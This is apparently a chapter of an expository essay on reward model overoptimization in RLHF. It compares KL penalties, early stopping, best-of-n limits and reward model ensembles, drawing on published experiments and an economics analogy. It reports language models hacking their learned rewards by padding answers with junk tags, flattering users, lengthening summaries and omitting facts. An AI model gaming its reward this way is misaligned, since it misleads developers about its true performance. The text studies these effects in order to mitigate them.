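The most important result for the comparison with pay comes from PPO runs with different KL penalty coefficients, in which the policy and reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. At any given KL from the reference policy, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the KL level off sooner, and the gold score levelled off with it. Gao and colleagues call this effect on the gold score "akin to early stopping".

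In this experiment, then, β changed how far along the curve a run went, but not the curve itself. A weak bonus has a similar effect when it keeps the worker out of the range where gaming dominates. But the developers could have gotten the same true reward without the penalty by stopping training at the right time.

The penalty did raise the learned reward at a given KL. This is expected, because the policy that maximizes learned reward minus β times KL earns the highest learned reward of any policy with the same KL. A penalized run that gets close to that policy should therefore beat an unpenalized run stopped at the same KL. True reward was no higher, so all of the extra learned reward was error. It is as if the worker earned a larger bonus for the same change in behavior, and the employer gained nothing. Because the gap between learned and true reward was always wider with a penalty, Gao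 and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs.

Gao and colleagues caution that they had "some evidence" that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings of the training algorithm), and they had mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO's limit on the size of each update also acts as an implicit penalty that slows drift from the reference policy, so an explicit penalty may have added little. They did not know why the implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit one.

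### KL and the amount of optimization

KL divergence is a good measure of how much a policy has been optimized within one method, where true reward peaks at consistent values of KL, but not across methods. Both the rise and the later fall in true reward took far more KL with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling, because best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy produced by the previous step.

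Gao and colleagues give two reasons why KL fails as a measure of optimization. The first is that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. Suppose a model chooses between British and American spelling by tossing a coin ten separate times in each response. If training makes it always choose British, that alone adds 6.9 nats, more than taking the best of 1,000 responses adds, even if readers like the answers just as much as before. The second is that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

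"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also plots true reward against learned reward instead of KL divergence, and there reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike. Reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in learned reward to match best-of-n at first, but then peaked at a higher true reward. How cautious a KL limit of 10 nats is therefore depends on the algorithm, just as the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward.

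### The same curve without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. The exponential formula can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy, so they can substitute that expression for the reward model's score and fit the policy directly to people's choices between responses. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which differ in how they score a mismatch with the human choice.

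*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 human comparisons. It tested three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) at seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL constraint, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a weak constraint often did best after a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse as their KL kept growing. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) repeated the experiment with a gold reward model as the judge and found the peak after 30 to 40 per cent of the data.

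Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. The best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well, so we can't determine from these data which of the two formulas is better. Both must fail far past the peak, where they predict win rates below zero.

Policy size mattered here, unlike in Gao's experiments. The smallest model drifted furthest and overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, barely overoptimized. The two results are largely compatible because the policy in direct alignment is also the reward model, so a larger policy should help for the same reason that a larger reward model helped in Gao's experiments.

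These methods don't query a reward model on unfamiliar responses, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave the policy badly underdetermined. If there are three possible responses and two raters disagree about which of the first two is better, the training loss is minimized by any policy that makes those two equally likely. That includes a policy that gives each a probability of one half and a policy that puts all its probability on the third response, which nobody has rated.

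Their results on length complicate the idea that a weak incentive is safe. They measured how much of the change in a response's log-probability its length alone could explain. Length explained more in smaller models and under tighter KL budgets. They suggest that a policy that can change only a little relies on the simplest feature that predicts human choices. If so, a strong KL penalty would limit how far the policy moves but make length account for a larger share of that movement. Correcting for length in the training objective did not remove the overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

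### Whether a penalty can beat stopping

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the rise and fall for best-of-n sampling and PPO with openly available models. For best-of-n, though, the fall was clearly visible with a feasible number of samples only after the researchers corrupted 25 per cent of the training labels. The fall evidently comes sooner when the reward model is worse.

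Later work disagrees about whether the penalty is equivalent to early stopping. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* describes the penalty in its own method in nearly the same words as Gao and colleagues. *ODIN* (2024), which studies policies that win reward by writing longer answers, is also consistent with the equivalence. In its experiments, a larger penalty held length down but kept the policy closer to its starting point and lowered its win score. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL but requires more training steps, which directly contradicts Gao's result.

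Some results that appear to favor the KL penalty don't show that it works better than early stopping. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO on an ordinary learned reward does much better with a KL penalty than without one, but if the unpenalized run went past its peak, stopping it earlier might have done just as well. When the reward model was built to underrate unfamiliar responses, the penalty made the results worse because it ruled out good policies far from the reference policy.

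*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the point at which true reward starts to fall depends on the kind of regularization. With an 8-billion-parameter gold model, true reward rose reliably only near the starting policy under every KL penalty coefficient tested. The paper's alternative gives the lowest possible value to any word choice that would not have occurred in the reward model's training data, regardless of distance from the starting policy. With this method, true reward kept rising at KL values where it had begun to fall in the penalized runs. The reward model picked the better response 76 per cent of the time when responses stayed within its training data and 58 per cent, not far above chance, when they did not. A KL penalty discourages departures from the starting policy equally whether or not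 they stay within that data.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) ran the best test so far comparing a penalty with early stopping, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, stopped every run according to its win rate during training, and tuned the strength of each form of restraint separately. If a penalty were only a way of stopping early, the unpenalized runs should have matched the penalized ones, but they did not. The table gives win rates against reference responses, judged by GPT-4.1-Nano.

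| Method | 0.5B parameters | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty, early stopping | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, early stopping | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularization, early stopping | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization penalizes large gradients, where the gradient is the direction and rate at which the reward improves fastest as the model's parameters change. The penalty is meant to keep training away from narrow spikes in the learned reward, which are more likely to be errors. It does not use an earlier policy, and it did best at every size.

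I would not treat the contradiction with Gao and colleagues as settled, because the 0.5B and 3B figures each come from a single training pipeline and because tuning a penalty gives several chances to get a good run. It is also plausible that the two results are compatible. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of responses, which removes PPO's implicit restraint, so the explicit penalty may have had a larger effect. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

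In a second experiment in the same paper, Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a gold reward model as the true reward, and periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy. In theory, i rounds of this with penalty β should lead to the same policy as a single penalty of β/i against the original reference. In practice, for a 1-billion-parameter model, the resets gave a higher gold score at a given KL than any fixed penalty they tried. The result evidently depends on the path training takes, which the formula for the optimum leaves out.

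The penalty's effect also depended on how easy the reward was to exploit. On grade-school mathematics problems, where a simple rule checked the answer and its format, the penalty lowered the final accuracy of a 0.5B model from 52.1 to 44.2 per cent and barely changed that of a 1.5B model. When a language model judged the answers instead, the 1.5B model started at 37.5 per cent and finished at 1.9 per cent without the penalty and 55.5 per cent with it. In the 0.5B model's unpenalized run with the judge, true accuracy peaked early while the judge's score kept rising and the model filled its answers with stray brackets and invented HTML tags, so stopping in time would have avoided part of the loss.

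## Stopping training early

Early stopping limits how long the policy trains on the learned reward, without changing that reward. The best time to stop is when true reward peaks, but developers cannot identify that peak from the learned reward, so they need some substitute for true reward.

### A triangle of outcomes

Suppose a model's answers vary in accuracy and polish, and the combinations it can reach fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), where the first number is accuracy. Along the side from (1, 0) to (0, 2), the model can gain polish only by giving up accuracy. The true reward is accuracy alone. The learned reward is 0.6 times accuracy plus 0.8 times polish, so it increases fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8).

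Training starts at (0, 0) and follows the steepest increase in learned reward. Accuracy and polish rise together until the policy reaches the far side at (0.6, 0.8), after a distance of 1, where true reward is 0.6. The policy then moves along that side towards (0, 2), and each unit of distance adds 0.45 to the learned reward and takes 0.45 off true reward. At (0, 2) the learned reward reaches its maximum of 1.6, and true reward is back to 0. The reward model's error is the same throughout, but it does no harm while the policy can improve both accuracy and polish. It starts to matter when improving one means giving up some of the other.

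If training instead runs to the end with a penalty of β/2 times the squared distance from (0, 0), the best point is the point of the triangle nearest to (0.6, 0.8)/β.

| β | Best point | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1/2 | (0.4, 1.2) | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | (0.2, 1.6) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 1/4 | (0, 2) | 1.6 | 0 |

As β falls from 1 to 0.25, the best point slides along the same side that the unpenalized climb follows. If the climb moves at a speed equal to the slope of the learned reward, as gradient ascent with small steps does, stopping at time t gives the same outcome as a penalty with β = 1/t. This is an idealized version of the equivalence that Gao and colleagues found in their PPO runs. The match depends on the triangle's shape, which keeps the path on a side once it reaches it. In a shape with more sides, the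 path can leave a side it reached earlier, and the two routes may then differ.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that the same geometry holds for any task with finitely many states and actions. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible descriptions fill a flat-sided solid whose corners are policies that never randomize, and any reward is a linear function on that solid. As training increases the learned reward, the policy crosses the interior, hits a face, changes direction, and may then hit more faces. True reward can start to fall at any of these turns. They also prove that on the steepest route, the learned reward never rises faster per unit of distance after a turn than before it.

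Their stopping rule uses this slowdown. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the learned reward and the true reward, as directions within the solid, is at most θ. They should stop when the learned reward gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the learned reward's vector. Until then, every reward within the angle θ of the learned reward is still rising, but past that point at least one of them is falling, and it could be the true reward.

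In the triangle the angle is 53 degrees and the vector has length 1, so the threshold is 0.8. The learned reward gains 1 per unit of distance on the way to the far side and 0.45 along it, so the rule stops the run at (0.6, 0.8), which is the peak. Any bound between 27 and 90 degrees would stop it at the same point. But if the designers wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would be 0.34 and the run would go all the way to (0, 2). Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the bound is too small, the result can be as bad as training without any rule.

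When the bound is right, the stopped policy has the best worst case of any policy on the path, over all rewards within the angle. But stopping can also forgo improvement. Suppose the designers had wanted polish instead of accuracy. Polish is 37 degrees from the learned reward, well within the bound, so the rule still stops at (0.6, 0.8), where polish is 0.8. Further training would have raised it to 2. The designers can't tell from the learned reward or the path which of the two situations they are in.

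Stopping early also lost a lot of true reward in the experiments. Karwowski and colleagues collected 30,400 results from small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They blended random pairs of rewards in different proportions to get learned rewards at a range of distances from the true one. One of their two ways of varying optimisation pressure was a bonus for randomness, which is the same as a KL penalty whose reference policy picks every action with equal probability. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases, and the stopping rule prevented the fall every time. But the average loss of true reward from stopping ranged from about 10 per cent in randomly generated environments to about 44 per cent in a grid bordered by a cliff. The median loss in the random environments was close to zero, while a quarter of the cliff runs lost more than 71 per cent.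 Losses were smaller when the angle between the learned and true rewards was small. Even among the cases where true reward did fall, a fitted line implies that stopping helped only when the fall exceeded about a fifth of the full range of true reward, though the fit is loose.

The 19.3 per cent figure is not a reliable forecast for real reward models. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which presents the paper, called drawing rewards uniformly at random "an extremely dubious assumption", because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. Blending the rewards partly answers this objection because it produces small angles as well as large ones. How often real reward models have large angles is still unknown.

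Karwowski and colleagues also use the same bound on the angle to derive the objective that gives the best worst case among all policies, including those off the path. This objective penalizes movement at right angles to the learned reward but not along it, whereas a KL penalty applies to both.

Applying the rule to a language model would be hard because developers would have to estimate how often the policy takes each action in each state. Karwowski and colleagues expect estimates from sampled behaviour to take a lot of resources and be noisy. They suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data, or directly from an expensive source of true reward such as expert judgement. The rule needs only one bound on the angle, set before training, but setting it still requires some knowledge of the true reward.

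### Stopping rules in practice

The simplest rule is to stop at a fixed KL divergence from the reference policy. Gao found that the performance of a small and a larger policy peaked at almost the same KL, which gives this rule some support as long as the training method and the reward model stay the same. A fixed number of training steps is less reliable. *SimHack* (2026) found that the same initial policy began to hack its reward at very different times when the curriculum, the number of sampled responses or the learning rate changed. How often a policy hacked before training didn't reliably predict the onset either, since one that rarely did so could discover an exploit and amplify it quickly. Onset also varies between runs of the same recipe, so *SimHack* uses earlier runs to predict a distribution of onset times. A KL budget should remove some of this variation, because a higher learning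 rate mostly makes the policy reach the same KL sooner, but it can't account for a change in the reward model's errors.

A second judge, kept out of training, gives more direct information. Two 2026 papers tested this in rubric-based training, where a language model checks each response against a list of criteria and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained with the cheap checker GPT-4o-mini improved on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. With a stronger and more expensive checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the policy was still improving at the last checkpoint, so there was no reason to stop. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall on ResearchQA, where the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak while the training score kept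 improving. In both cases, developers who watched only the training score would have missed the peak.

*EvalStop* (2026) automates the check for companies that run many training jobs at once, stopping a job when its scores on downstream evaluations indicate overoptimization. In a simulated mix of healthy and reward-hacking runs, 98 per cent of the runs it stopped were hacking, and it stopped 1.5 per cent of the healthy ones. Two simpler rules, stopping every run at a fixed stage and stopping when the training loss levels off, either stopped far too many healthy runs or caught half as many hacking ones. Nobody has yet validated *EvalStop* on records of real training.

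In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose using the share of outlier responses as a signal for when to stop training. They train the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict human choices, then compare its internal representation of each new response with those of responses from the model before reinforcement learning. A response is an outlier if it lies so far from the earlier ones that chance would produce such a distance less than, say, 1 per cent of the time. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers, while normal responses from the trained policy were not. The method needs no new judgements during the run. Like KL, though, it measures departure from earlier behaviour, so responses that are unusual because they are better could also raise the share of outliers.

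Fresh human judgements come closest to the true reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends them for the final system, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. Using them to find the peak takes many comparisons because neighbouring checkpoints differ only slightly. If developers compare each checkpoint with a fixed baseline, detecting a 3-percentage-point drop in win rate with a margin of two standard errors takes about 2,200 comparisons per checkpoint, or 22,000 for ten checkpoints. Developers can use fewer because true reward is fairly flat near its peak, so catching a large overshoot matters more than finding the exact top.

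### Choosing n in best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling poses the same problem without any training, since someone has to choose n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* uses the term *hacking threshold* for the point beyond which more selection lowers true reward. It compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the reward model has often overrated the response with the highest learned reward.

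Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses whose learned reward is at percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1. The average true reward of the chosen response is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, the weight n · uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1. In an invented example, Q(u) = u − 0.5u²⁰, so true reward rises with the score up to about the 89th percentile and then drops to 0.5 at the top. The integral is then V(n) = n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 20). The average true reward is 0.48 for a single random response, peaks at 0.75 for the best of 8, and falls to 0.60 for the best of 64 and 0.51 for the best of 1,000.

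Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that V can turn down only if Q does. If Q has a single peak, developers can safely stop at the first n where one more sample adds nothing. To estimate Q, they need responses with known true reward. They use half of these to choose a cap on n and the other half to check that the cap helps. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, downturns were rare and all occurred in code generation. In a separate test on 500 mathematics problems with 256 answers each, one reward model clearly failed when it had to score answers without seeing the questions. Hiding the questions lowered its best n from 64 to 4, and by n = 256 the share of correct choices had dropped 6 percentage points below its peak.

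Ordinary tests of reward models can miss such failures because they average over all responses, whereas at n = 64 about half of the chosen responses come from the top 1 per cent of scores. Gui and colleagues also warn against extrapolating, since a curve still rising at the largest n tested may turn down at larger n.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, try to do without labels. Suppose that the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normally distributed, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, a small n favours the correct ones and a large n the wrong ones. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

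n = exp[ (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2(σ₂ − σ₁)² ].

Yano and colleagues fit two normal distributions to unlabelled scores, assume that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers, and use the formula to decide when to stop sampling. The estimate is very sensitive to the gap between the standard deviations. If the means differ by 1, a gap of 0.4 gives n = 23, and a gap of 0.3 gives about 260. The assumption fails if the reward model rates a common kind of wrong answer above the right ones, which is when a stopping rule matters most.

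Choosing n might also help developers choose β. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes "best-of-Poisson" sampling, which draws the number of responses at random from a Poisson distribution. When scores are converted to percentiles, the resulting policy is within 0.007 nats of the best policy under a KL penalty. Developers could therefore try many penalty strengths by sampling from the reference policy, without training a new model for each one. They would still need some true-reward scores to see which strength is best, and a real training run may not follow the theoretical optimum.

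### Capped and cancelled bonuses

An employer who worries about gaming can pay a modest bonus, cap a large one, or run a strong scheme and cancel it once gaming appears. Early stopping is most like the last option, because the reward applies at full strength until the developers withdraw it, before the policy has finished responding. In the triangle, early stopping and a weak incentive both lead to (0.6, 0.8). With β = 1 the policy stays there however long training lasts, but a policy stopped there without a penalty would continue towards (0, 2) if training resumed. Similarly, an employer can leave a modest bonus in place for years but has to monitor a strong scheme.

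Once a worker reaches a cap, he has no incentive to go further. In the triangle, capping the learned reward at 1 would stop the climb at (0.6, 0.8), since nothing beyond that point scores higher. Capping it at 1.4 would let the climb continue to (0.2, 1.6) and lose two thirds of the true reward. The employer has the same difficulty, because he has to know roughly where gaming begins before he can set the cap.

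Developers can undo their mistakes more easily than employers can. They can save copies of the policy during a run and go back to the best one, while a school that cancels its test bonus can't make its teachers forget how to drill students for the test. But employers often learn about gaming without looking for it, because parents, customers or colleagues complain while the scheme is still running. Nobody is using the policy's answers during a training run, so developers find out about gaming only if they check for it.

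## Ensembles of reward models

Unlike early stopping, an ensemble changes the learned reward. Developers lower a response's reward when separately fitted reward models give it widely different scores. Where the scores agree, the incentive keeps its full strength.

### Combining the scores

Developers usually build an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained language model several times on the same human comparisons, with a different random seed each time. The seed determines details such as the order of the data and the starting weights of the scoring layer. The resulting models are about equally accurate on comparisons like those they trained on, but they can score unfamiliar responses very differently. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, describes ensembles as the predominant method, with uncertainty measured by the variance of the members' scores.

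The scores need a common scale before they can be combined. Human comparisons determine only the difference between two scores, so a reward model that adds an offset of 10 to every score for a given prompt fits the data just as well. The lowest score in the ensemble might then come from the model with the lowest offset, whatever the response. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small term to each reward model's training loss that pulls the two scores in every pair towards a sum of zero.

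Three rules for combining the scores are common:

- The mean is the average of the members' scores.
- The worst case is the lowest of the members' scores.
- The variance penalty is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where the developers choose λ.

Suppose five reward models score three responses. Response A is a plain, correct answer. Response B is fluent but contains a false claim that only one of the models penalizes. Response C flatters the user, and all five models overrate it because the human raters liked flattery.

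| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.2 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, −4 | 4 | −4 | 0.8 |
| C | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

B has a higher mean score than A. The variance of B's scores is 16, so a variance penalty with a coefficient of 0.2 lowers its mean by 3.2 and puts it below A. Ranking by worst-case score also puts B below A. C ranks first under every rule.

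The variance penalty ranks A above B only if λ is above 0.125. At 0.1, B scores 2.4 and still beats A. The threshold also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. The worst-case score has no parameter to tune, but one model's mistakenly low score can rule out a good response.

### How much ensembles help

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Thomas Coste and colleagues, tested the three rules in a copy of Gao's experiment. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and most of the reward models had 44 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled the comparisons. Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in their random seeds. Because human raters often disagree about 25 per cent of the time or more, the researchers ran everything twice, once with clean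 labels and once with 25 per cent of them flipped.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30 per cent over the average single reward model with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Optimizing the ensemble's worst-case reward or penalizing variance among its members did not lead to overoptimization. Optimizing the mean reward did when labels were noisy, since one badly mistaken member can still pull up the average.

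Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, optimizing the worst case or penalizing variance reduced it but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without notably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered final performance. The ensemble therefore allowed an incentive 20 times as strong.

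The variance of scores within the ensemble helps to explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance rose by about 2.5 times when PPO maximized the mean, as the policy moved towards responses that some members overrated. With a variance penalty of 0.1, the variance rose by only about 20 per cent. Final performance improved noticeably when the ensemble grew from three members to four, but little when it grew from four to five.

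However, the design left out an important kind of error, the consistent mistakes that human raters make when they prefer flattering answers. The flipped labels were random, so they had no pattern for every reward model to learn.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached more cautious conclusions. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, and the resulting 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. But when two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one only 26 per cent of the time if their pretraining seeds differed, and 43 per cent of the time if only their fine-tuning seeds differed.

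Varying the pretraining seed also gave better ensembles. In best-of-64 sampling of summaries with the largest reward models, the chosen summary beat one from the original policy 85.3 per cent of the time with a single model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble that varied the fine-tuning seed, and 90 per cent with one that varied the pretraining seed. The method of combining the rewards mattered less. Taking the mean was usually best or close to it, and taking the lowest reward was generally worse, unlike in Coste's experiments with noisy labels.

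The table shows how an ensemble interacts with the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. It gives the average reward that a much larger reward model assigns to a dialogue assistant trained on the smallest reward models (220 million parameters). The ensembles use the mean of their members' rewards.

| Penalty coefficient β | Single reward model | Ensemble, different fine-tuning seeds | Ensemble, different pretraining seeds |
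|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

When the KL penalty is strong, the choice of reward model makes little difference. As the penalty weakens, the policy trained on a single reward model starts losing reward first. It does best at β = 0.1, while the policy trained on an ensemble with different pretraining seeds does best at β = 0.05 and reaches a higher reward. This fits the economists' rule that a better performance measure justifies a stronger bonus. But the ensemble policy also loses reward when β falls to 0.025.

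These figures may overstate the benefit of ensembles because the large reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the small ones and could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those comparisons, as the judge. With this judge, ensembles still beat single reward models, but the win rate fell more often as KL grew.

### Cheaper ensembles

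A full ensemble takes several times the memory and computation of one reward model throughout training, and pretraining each member separately takes far more computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls the resource demands of ensembles prohibitive for large models that developers score during training. Most versions that need fewer resources make the members share more of their parameters, which also makes the members more alike.

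*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gave one language model three separate scoring layers, or heads, and used the lowest of their scores as the reward. It compared this with ordinary PPO and with an ensemble of three complete reward models. The policy and reward models each had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model served as the true reward. Training with the three-headed model avoided much of the decline in true reward seen with ordinary PPO and ended with about the same true reward as the full ensemble. The three-headed model needed less memory than the full ensemble and one pass through the training data instead of three.

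One possible explanation for the result is that complete reward models fine-tuned from the same language model are not very independent either, so using three heads on one shared network loses little. Similarity was a problem, however, in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), which gave each member its own small set of adjustments to a shared model, a technique called LoRA. Different random starting points left the members too similar to provide a useful measure of uncertainty, so the researchers added a training term that pushes them apart. A survey of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of heads.

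*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights into a single model, so scoring a response takes no more compute than it would with any one of them. According to Google DeepMind's slides on the method, averaging works because models that start from the same pretrained parameters stay close enough for their averages to be usable. The need for a shared starting point rules out varying the pretraining seed, which gave the best ensembles in Eisenstein's experiments.

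The averaged model also returns only one score for each response, so developers can no longer see whether the original models disagreed and cannot apply the worst case or a variance penalty. An averaged model should therefore treat response B roughly as the mean does. Ramé and colleagues reported good results on summarization, but Roger Montti, in *Search Engine Journal*, quotes their caveat that the method does not completely remove "spurious correlations or biases inherent in the preference data".

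*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* instead trains one reward model to predict several quantiles of the reward. The median is the score, and the width of the interval between outer quantiles measures the uncertainty. This restores a warning signal with about as much compute as one model. It is harder to establish whether the intervals widen late in policy training, when the policy finds responses far from the reward model's data.

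### Errors that every member shares

No rule for combining scores can catch a case like response C, and Eisenstein and colleagues found several real examples. After training on an ensemble, about half of the dialogue assistant's answers were lists, against about 8 per cent of the answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the passages they copied from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid false statements. The members of these ensembles had different pretraining seeds, the most diverse option available, and policies trained on individual members showed the same habits.

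Ensembles measure uncertainty well near the training examples that separate good from bad responses, but underestimate it far from them. If raters slightly preferred longer summaries, every reward model in the ensemble learns that length is good and extends the pattern to lengths that no rater ever saw. The policy then writes longer summaries because they score highly, and the reward models agree too closely for their variance to reveal the problem.

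Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this limit applies to any method that uses only the members' scores. Suppose the true reward of a response is 6 and all five reward models are right. Now suppose its true reward is −4 and all five overrate it by 10. The scores are identical, so telling the cases apart requires outside evidence about quality.

They also calculate how much a partly shared error reduces the benefit of averaging. If J reward models each make errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is κ, the error of their mean has variance

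σ² · [ 1/J + κ(J − 1)/J ],

while the expected variance among their scores, once the models are on a common scale, is σ²(1 − κ)(J − 1)/J.

If five reward models each have error variance σ² and their errors are independent, the error variance of their mean score is 0.2σ². If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, it is 0.6σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ². At a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.92σ², while the expected variance among the five scores is 0.08σ². Developers who treat low variance among the scores as a sign of reliability would therefore be most confident when averaging reduces the error least.

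Choosing the highest-scoring response amplifies the error that remains after averaging the reward models. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the highest-scoring of K responses is overrated on average by at most √(2v ln K), apart from a constant for each prompt, where v is the variance of the error in the models' mean score. For K = 32 and an error standard deviation of σ = 1 for each model, this limit is 2.63 for one model, 2.04 for five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.18 for five models with independent errors.

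Afrin and Shihab audited existing reward models and estimated that panels of four were worth only about 1.5 independent models. The estimate may be too low, because they measured each model's error against the score of another learned judge, and they show that any noise in that judge's scores looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. Using a second, unrelated judge removes the distortion if the two judges' errors are independent. But on open-ended prompts, their two judges tended to rank responses in opposite orders (correlation −0.21), so it was unclear which was closer to the truth.

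Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because the answer is known. In a second audit, Afrin and Shihab chose the best of up to 32 answers to grade-school problems using every combination of five reward models. All five together picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single models, and overrated the chosen answer less. With all five models and 32 answers, choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer on 10 per cent of the problems and choosing by the worst-case score on 10.8 per cent, a difference well within chance. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so the test could not detect small differences between the rules.

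### Noise and the size of a bonus

Economists have a reason for weak pay that is separate from the teacher's neglected essays, and it resembles the variance penalty. Return to the textbook contract, in which measured output is effort e plus luck. Let the luck be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ², let effort cost the worker ce²/2, and add a fixed wage w to her bonus of b for each unit of output. She dislikes risk, so she values uncertain pay at its mean minus ρ/2 times its variance, where ρ is her risk aversion. The variance of her pay is b²σ², so the contract is worth

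w + be − ce²/2 − ρb²σ²/2

to her. She chooses e = b/c. The employer has to set w high enough for her to accept the job, so he pays for both her effort and her exposure to luck. He therefore does best by maximizing output minus these two costs. Substituting e = b/c gives

b/c − b²/(2c) − ρb²σ²/2.

The slope of this expression is (1 − b)/c − ρbσ², which is zero at

b = 1/(1 + ρcσ²).

The best bonus gets weaker as the measure gets noisier. If ρ and c are both 1, it is 1 for a perfect measure, 0.5 when σ² is 1 and 0.2 when σ² is 4.

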